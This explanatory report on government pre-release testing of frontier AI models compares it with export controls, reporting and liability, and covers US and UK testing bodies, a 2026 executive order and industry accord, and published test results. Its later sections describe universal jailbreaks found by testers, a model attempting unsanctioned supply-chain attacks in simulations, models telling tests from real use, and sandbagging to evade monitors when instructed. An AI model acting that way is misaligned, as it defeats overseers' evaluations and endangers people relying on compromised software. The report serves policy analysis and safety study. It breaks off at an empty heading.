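# Government access to AI models before release, compared with export controls, mandatory reporting and liability

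## Four instruments and the point at which each acts

In pre-release review, a government, or another organization acting on its behalf, tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer releases it. The review concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Governments fear that such a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, or could act outside its developer's control, and that nobody would discover the danger until the model was in wide use.

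Governments have three other instruments against the same risks. Export controls restrict what a company may sell or send to foreigners. They have long covered the specialised chips used to train models, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to two models from the American developer Anthropic. Mandatory reporting obliges developers to tell the authorities about their models, their precautions and their accidents. Liability lets people who suffer harm claim damages from whoever caused it. All four instruments act at different points in a model's life, which determines much of what each can do.

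### From buying chips to causing harm

| Stage | What happens | Instruments that act |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and training | The developer buys or rents chips and trains the model | Export controls on chips |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff use the model | Reporting at set dates; pre-release review, towards the end |
| Release | Outsiders get access | Export controls on models |
| Use | Customers work with the model and some try to misuse it | Reporting at set dates and after incidents; export controls on models |
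| Harm | Someone suffers a loss | Liability; reporting after incidents |

To build a frontier model, a developer first needs a very large number of chips. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first and most computationally intensive phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections in a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain, to improve its performance. These strengths, called weights, are numbers stored in a file, and whoever holds the file can run a copy of the model. Further training then fits the model to particular jobs and teaches it to refuse some requests.

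Because AI development depends so much on chips, a government that controls their sale can slow down developers in other countries. These controls give the government no information about what a model built at home can do. Developers can also get around them through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so it helps a developer catch up but is not enough by itself to take the lead.

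Before customers see a model, the developer's own staff often put it to work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that developed it. Companies often run these internal copies with fewer safeguards, and may let them change experimental code or start new training runs, which a public chatbot cannot do. Users complain about a released model, researchers probe it and journalists write about it, but outsiders learn very little about internal use unless the developer discloses it. A rule that begins to apply when a company sells a system can therefore miss a period in which the model is already helping to build its successor. California's law on frontier models is an exception because it requires developers to file quarterly summaries on internal use.

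Pre-release review usually comes at the end of this stage, when there is a model to test and the developer can still fix it or hold it back. Delay is probably also most damaging to the developer at this point, because the money has been spent and competitors are close behind.

How much control remains after a model's release depends on the form of the release. If customers use the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the company can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards or cut a customer off. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the copies, and a skilled user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A developer may also first give a few trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, early access so they can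 find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Export controls on models restrict who may have access. A government can impose them before release or, as in June 2026, on models that the public is already using, but they can do little about weights that are already on thousands of private computers.

Once a model is in use, much of the protection against harm comes from safeguards such as training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, filters that block harmful questions or answers, and monitoring for misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team of government testers in London who broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got hacking tips out of it. The team has found major gaps in every leading model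 it tested. Developers also keep changing a model after release, through further training and connections to new data, so test results become less reliable over time. Reporting duties continue while the model is in use, and some apply only when something goes wrong. The California law, for example, gives a developer 15 days to report an incident.

Liability acts last, when a court looks at what happened and decides who pays. Lawyers call this acting *ex post*, after the harm, and they call review or a chip control *ex ante*, before it. Liability can also have an effect before any harm occurs, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues count liability and insurance among the incentives that could draw more money into protecting society from AI, given that developers now bear only part of the potential cost of the risks.

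### Requests, requirements and approvals

Officials use words like "access" and "testing" for arrangements that bind developers to very different degrees. If the government only requests access, the developer can refuse. If the law requires testing, the developer must submit the model but may still be free to release it whatever the testers find. If the law requires approval, the developer cannot legally release the model without the government's consent, as with a new medicine.

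In the United States, federal pre-release review is formally voluntary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* lists five developers with testing agreements in May 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed the following month, kept review voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of licensing or mandatory clearance.

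Whether government access is still voluntary is disputed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models served as a threat to every other developer, and that requests have since worked as approvals. The think tank is a harsh critic of the administration, and its case rests partly on inference about what companies feared. The mechanism is still plausible, because companies are more likely to comply with a request when the government also has a power that could take their product off the market.

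### The public bodies involved

The American testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The government renamed the unit in 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its new title and its task of making voluntary agreements with developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that by November the centre had a budget of $10 million a year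 and no permanent leader, and that publication of its research had halted.

Another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers export controls on dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists semiconductors among them.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release but has no regulatory power. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

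The European Union's counterpart, the AI Office within the European Commission, enforces rules under the EU's AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, request information from their developers and apply sanctions (European Commission, *European AI Office*). This enforcement began on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

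### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

Pre-release review was largely a specialist subject until 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 successes when the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this. The skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a statement of the model's purpose would not have revealed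 it. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defenders, so it is unclear how the model would fare against a well-protected one. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners and over 40 other organisations, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic was in talks with US officials throughout, but the company decided who got access and who had to wait.

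### Five questions

The four instruments differ in when they act, what the government learns from them, what it can compel with them, whom they reach and where they fail.

An instrument that acts early has to rely on guesses about what a model will do. When Anthropic was gathering the chips for Mythos, nobody could have measured what the model would do to a web browser. More evidence is available to instruments that act later, but people may already have been harmed by then.

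What a government learns about a model depends on who examines it. Its own testers can try things that the developer never thought of. A report contains only what the developer puts in it, and Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York require summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, and have no independent means of verifying the summaries. Testers do not see everything either. UK AISI writes of privileged access to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how top models are trained and created. Access may well vary by company.

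The body with the most technical expertise does not always have the power to compel. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the American centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but that neither developers nor the rest of the federal government have any legal duty to listen to them. BIS can impose binding restrictions, but only on exports, and whether a model is safe for users at home falls outside that remit.

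A voluntary agreement covers only the developers who sign it, but models from other developers can pose risks too. CAISI has also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. Such an assessment can warn American users, but it cannot stop anyone from obtaining the weights.

Each instrument can fail in a different way. Testers can miss a dangerous ability, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A rival can get around chip controls by obtaining chips through a third country or making do with fewer. A reporting duty produces no information when the developer has not noticed the problem or keeps quiet about it. A damages claim recovers little when nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, or when the harm exceeds what the responsible company can pay.

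## How voluntary pre-release review works

American developers share their models with the government under two overlapping voluntary arrangements. The older one is a set of agreements between individual companies and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. President Trump added the newer one by executive order in June 2026. It gives the leading role to national security agencies, above all the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks.

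### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Each agreed to give NIST, the centre's parent agency, access to its major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

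On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Axios called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. NIST's announcement only outlines the terms, and Reuters reported in June that the details had since disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

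Testing starts when a developer gives CAISI an unreleased model. Companies often supply a version with reduced safeguards, but a full assessment also needs the ordinary version, because only there can testers measure how hard it is to get past the refusals and filters. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because the answers to some of the most worrying questions are secret. For example, a tester can hardly judge a model's advice on a weapon without knowing how the weapon works. CAISI may continue testing after release, and some of the models it had examined by May were still unreleased.

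In return, the developer gets information. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", which presumably means that testers point out weaknesses and the company decides whether to fix them. The announcement mentions no certificate or clearance. A company can also avoid negotiating with multiple agencies, because Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, though, the executive order brought in several more agencies.

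### Executive Order 14409

In May, Trump indefinitely postponed signing a different order after technology companies raised last-minute concerns. He told reporters that "certain aspects" of the text had not pleased him, according to heise online's *Trump halts key regulation for AI models*. Review under that draft was reportedly also voluntary and gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release, compared with 30 days in the order Trump signed on 2 June. The 90-day figure deserves some caution because it comes from a report on a minor financial site, Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*.

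*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to prepare the review. They had to develop a classified process for benchmarking a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is over the threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government then together select the trusted partners that will get the model early. Elsewhere the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as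 possible recipients of covered models.

The director of the NSA has the central role, but the wording leaves some doubt about what it is. The sentence that gives the director "such a determination" follows a clause about setting the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, take it to mean that the director decides which models exceed the threshold. Mingyan Liu finds both powers in the text. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she objects to combining them because no outside expert can catch a mistake in the standard or its application if one official controls both.

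The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Commerce Department, which holds the testing agreements with the companies, is not on that list and has only a consulting role, through NIST, in preparing the process as a whole. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the classified evaluation by national security agencies was not part of the earlier arrangements with Commerce. A developer with a CAISI agreement therefore has to work out how that agreement fits with the classified evaluation, and WilmerHale expects hard negotiation over what a company hands over, including trade secrets and model weights. The Congressional Research Service says participants may also face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the company's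 own attempts to break it.

The reviewing agencies also want to use the models. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security bodies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. The order itself is mostly about strengthening government network defences, and it sets up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to share newly found software flaws. Early access helps with network defence as much as with safety testing. An agency that is keen to start using a model may examine it less rigorously, though no evidence of this has become public.

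### What the 30 days come before

The order's 30-day window ends on the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe it simply as the 30 days before release. If a company plans to give banks and utilities a new model on 1 October, for example, it could give the government access from 1 September. The order doesn't specify how long the partners then have the model before everyone else, so the government could have access much more than a month before the public.

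The government's access period is "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the terms. If a company has no partner stage and goes straight to a general release, the text does not clearly set a date from which to count.

Theo Bearman, one of the researchers whose comments Rosen and O'Brien collected, thinks the agencies will need as much time as they can get. Outside evaluators who work with AI companies have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time allowed, and the agencies must also use the model to find flaws in their own systems during the same weeks. He argues for longer windows and for clear expectations about what a company does with the findings before it passes the model on. The order sets no such expectations, so a developer can receive a bad result on day 29 and give the model to its partners the next day.

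Section 3(c) of the order bars any reading of section 3 that would "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. WilmerHale concludes that the government cannot veto a launch and that participating developers keep control of its timing.

The clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority that other laws give an agency. Export control law is one such authority, and the claim that review has become licensing in practice rests on its use in June. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not rely on the order to sue an agency that kept a model for 40 days. WilmerHale adds that the voluntary terms may end up in government contracts and procurement standards. Refusal could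 then become expensive for a company that sells to federal agencies.

Two kinds of model can fall outside the process even when their developer is willing to cooperate. The threshold measures only cyber capability, so a model that gave excellent help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. Bearman wants the threshold to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and the ability to speed up AI research. CAISI's agreements are broader and cover national security risks in general. O'Brien is more concerned about models that a company keeps for itself. The 30 days are counted back from a release to partners, so a model that never goes to partners has no date to count from. He wants the NSA to benchmark these internal models too, whatever the company plans to do with them.

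### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", but the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the document with companies in staff-level meetings. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. On 10 September CBS News reported that the text was still unpublished.

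Almost everything outsiders know about the contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on several unnamed people who knew about the meetings. The table compares their account with the official text.

| Point | Official text of the order | Press reports on the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; neither term has a clear definition |
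| Open models | No mention | Outside the framework, with an explicit statement that it does not restrict them once released |
| Version to submit | Models "under development" | Versions as close to public release as possible |
| Protection of the model | Confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements | Limits on employees' access, high-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model |
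| Who reviews | The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting others | Various officials, with no single office in charge |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government select them together | Unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can |

The storage rules suggest that the government may hold copies of some models instead of only accessing them through an API. Such copies would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, which probably explains the logs and the limits on access. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

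Asking for near-final versions helps because results from an early version may not apply to the product customers get. But the closer a model is to launch, the less time the developer has to retrain it and the more money it loses by waiting, so a serious finding would severely test its willingness to cooperate.

The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a test can change the outcome only before release. But there are practical reasons for the exclusion. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, and a burden on American open models alone would help their Chinese competitors. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* also reports that Nvidia staff took part in the meetings, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an advocate of open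 models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Whether this affected the text is unknown.

### For and against secrecy

The White House declined to comment to Axios on its decision not to publish. The case for keeping the benchmark secret is easy to make. If a test of hacking ability were public, attackers could learn which tasks the government considers most dangerous, and they could use published scores to choose which model to use or steal. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, so the result would mean little. Companies may also share more if they are confident that rivals will not see it. This matters a lot in a voluntary system, because a developer that fears a leak can decline to take part.

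Critics mostly object to the secrecy of the rules. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. Axios noted that other developers, researchers and allied governments have to guess how the process works. The Next Web argues that a classified benchmark, an undisclosed threshold and a 30-day preview together amount in practice to a gate that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge. This somewhat overstates what the order requires, since a developer may lawfully release a model without submitting it. The argument is more persuasive for a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government and cannot find out in advance what the government expects.

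The order classifies only the benchmarking process and neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework. There is a strong case for keeping the test questions secret, but little reason to withhold the rules on how long a review lasts, who may take part and how a developer can dispute a finding. Those rules would help an attacker very little, and they are the parts of the framework that other companies and Congress most need to see.

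Liu's proposals would make the process more transparent without revealing the tests. She would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and contracts with the Defense Department, and they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and resources, which is a difficulty when the whole window is 30 days.

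### The state of the testing centre

CAISI has had to take on this work with a small budget and no permanent director. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director. OpenAI is among those asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which is unusual for a company that the centre tests. OpenAI may prefer a competent federal tester to many different state regulators, and it may also want the expertise.

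CAISI stopped publishing reports on AI models in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that administration officials told the centre to pause them while the government implemented the executive order. In August members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. By November, three months after the White House had declared the framework complete, the centre was still not publishing. If implementation was the reason for the pause, either it has taken much longer than officials said or the pause has continued for some other reason.

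The White House has meanwhile drawn the centre closer. In November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* carried a Reuters summary of a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. As early as the spring, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre. A White House official said that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

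These accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they agree on the direction. Some observers see an advantage, because officials near the president may find it easier to get money and attention, and CAISI has been short of both. Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed a favoured company. The halt in publication makes this fear hard to settle, because outsiders can't check whether the conclusions are becoming biased and would have to rely on a leak. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*) that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

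### Who tests first

The UK's AI Security Institute also works by agreement with developers. The leading companies it tests are mostly American, so unlike CAISI, it depends on a foreign government as well as on the developers for access. But its budget is about eight times CAISI's.

In September 2026, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg,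 in a report carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to widen access gradually, according to *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report on the dispute from Reporter.gr. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but wrote that his staff still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

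The official's claim of a settled policy is difficult to check. British testers had examined Claude Mythos Preview in the spring and GPT-6 Astra later, so the US did not keep every new model from them, but the American government may have seen both models first. The request also fits the June order, which gives the US government its 30 days before "other trusted partners", if the British are among them, but nobody outside the process knows whether they are.

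The argument for giving CAISI access before the British institute is that a model good at finding software flaws can also be used in attacks, so a government will want to repair its own networks before anyone else can probe them. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm to the British institute or the companies, but a long one would harm both countries. The institute has more money than CAISI, and a second team's tests may find what the first team missed. British results are also more likely to reach the public while CAISI is not publishing.

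The British government played the matter down and said the institute continued to work closely with the US government and both companies. The timing was poor for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations that week proposing a single set of global principles and a leading role for the institute in AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### The accord of September 2026

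A few days later, on 29 September, Trump signed a one-page accord on the companies' own checks with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May, while Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the document, whose title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of control:

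- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it does what its developer intends) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- an external auditor or evaluator that independently assesses the same controls;
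- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

None of this gives the government a model to test. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, a line CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* also reports. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that with the June order the administration wanted to look at models itself, but that by the autumn accord it was endorsing what Trump called "self-policing". The order remains in force, so only the emphasis has changed. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testing if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators.

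An external auditor can be a real check because it can look at training and internal use, which a short government review before release may never cover. But AI companies hire the auditors and can limit their access or stop using them, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce it. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

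On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff and have 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

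The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the force met the six companies. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The wording on board committees is softer, saying that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January to review compliance.

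## What pre-release tests have found and what they miss

The September accord relies mostly on the companies' own checks. The best public evidence of what government testers can add came a year earlier, in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described how CAISI and UK AISI had attacked their products and what the companies changed as a result.

### Flaws that developers fixed

In July 2025, CAISI looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates software on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the design, and later attacked the version the public was using. It found two new flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the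 user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

At first the flaws looked harmless because other protections seemed to stop anyone from using them. OpenAI writes that CAISI's team initially thought so, while CyberScoop attributes the mistake to OpenAI's engineers. If testing had ended at that point, the result would have been reassuring.

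UK AISI spent longer testing whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop someone from getting help with biological weapons. This work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could continue where a real attacker would have lost access. The two teams met about once a week. The testers would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would try again.

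UK AISI's testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI made engineering fixes, changed how it enforced its policies, and further trained its classifiers, which are separate programs that screen questions and answers. The testers were mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of forbidden requests. Towards the end, finding one took sophisticated work and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

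Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses against jailbreaks, and the institutes tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of work, with daily contact in critical phases. The testers had access to models at every level of protection, from none to full, to documents on the design and its known weaknesses, and to the classifiers' scores. They found a universal jailbreak that evaded the filters. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response, because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones open. Other findings led to narrower fixes.

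Both companies chose what to publish, and neither mentions a finding that delayed a release. The public bodies have confirmed the companies' accounts in outline. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the in-depth access, and CAISI refers to concrete security improvements that resulted from its work. Some of the flaws were found only after customers had the product, so the companies' accounts support continued testing at least as much as a check before release. UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities before models were deployed, according to a government report cited in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

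### Results for 2026 models

UK AISI has published most of the informative tests of 2026 models. The Decoder and *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* give its results for GPT-5.5. The security company Penligent summarises what OpenAI disclosed about the institute's findings on GPT-5.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model that was already public.

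| Model | Tester, access and effort | Main results | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI; up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt on simulated networks | An average of 22 of 32 steps in an attack that would take a human about 20 hours; failed on a second network | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI; six hours of expert work on the safeguards | Completed the same 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts; one jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request tested | Several updates to the safeguards |
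| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI; several rounds before launch | Universal jailbreaks in every round, some within hours | Fixes for the specific attacks reported |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI; weights downloaded after release and run on its own servers | Overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier; no refusals on 10 tasks of building software attacks | None reported |

OpenAI reproduced and fixed the attacks on GPT-5.6 that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported, but AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones. Safeguards are still getting harder to break. For certain kinds of request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

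Government testers can also correct a developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test, whose answers Z.ai could not have included in the training data. Similarly, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4, another Chinese open-weight model, did worse on some tests that its developer had not reported. The GLM-5.2 assessment is dated July, so the halt in publication that the press dated to June was not yet complete, at least for Chinese models. Much less is public about how CAISI's work changed American models in 2026, apart from its retest of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 in connection with the export controls.

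A government's findings about GPT-6 Astra complicate its developer's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Both results can be true, since a model can improve on average and get worse in one kind of situation. Customers had been using Astra for more than three weeks when AISI published its finding.

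### What a failed attempt can prove

If a model breaks into a simulated network during a test, that proves it can do so. The 2024 paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* treats such a success as a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because it might succeed on another attempt, or with better tools or more computing time.

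A test with too few attempts can miss a dangerous ability by chance. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of independent attempts. A tester who stops after ten attempts has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%, of succeeding at least once.

UK AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office systems that come first. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate network in 6 of 10. The newer version may simply have been more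 capable, but anyone who had relied on the April failure would still have been wrong about Mythos Preview a month later.

Test results also depend on the computing budget. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more. A later UK AISI study found that higher limits change both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. An attacker with more money than the testers might therefore get better results from the same model.

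A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model underperformed in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do this, so they do not show that Astra sandbags unprompted. They do show that a low score and an innocent-looking chain of reasoning would not be enough to rule out sandbagging.

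### Time and access

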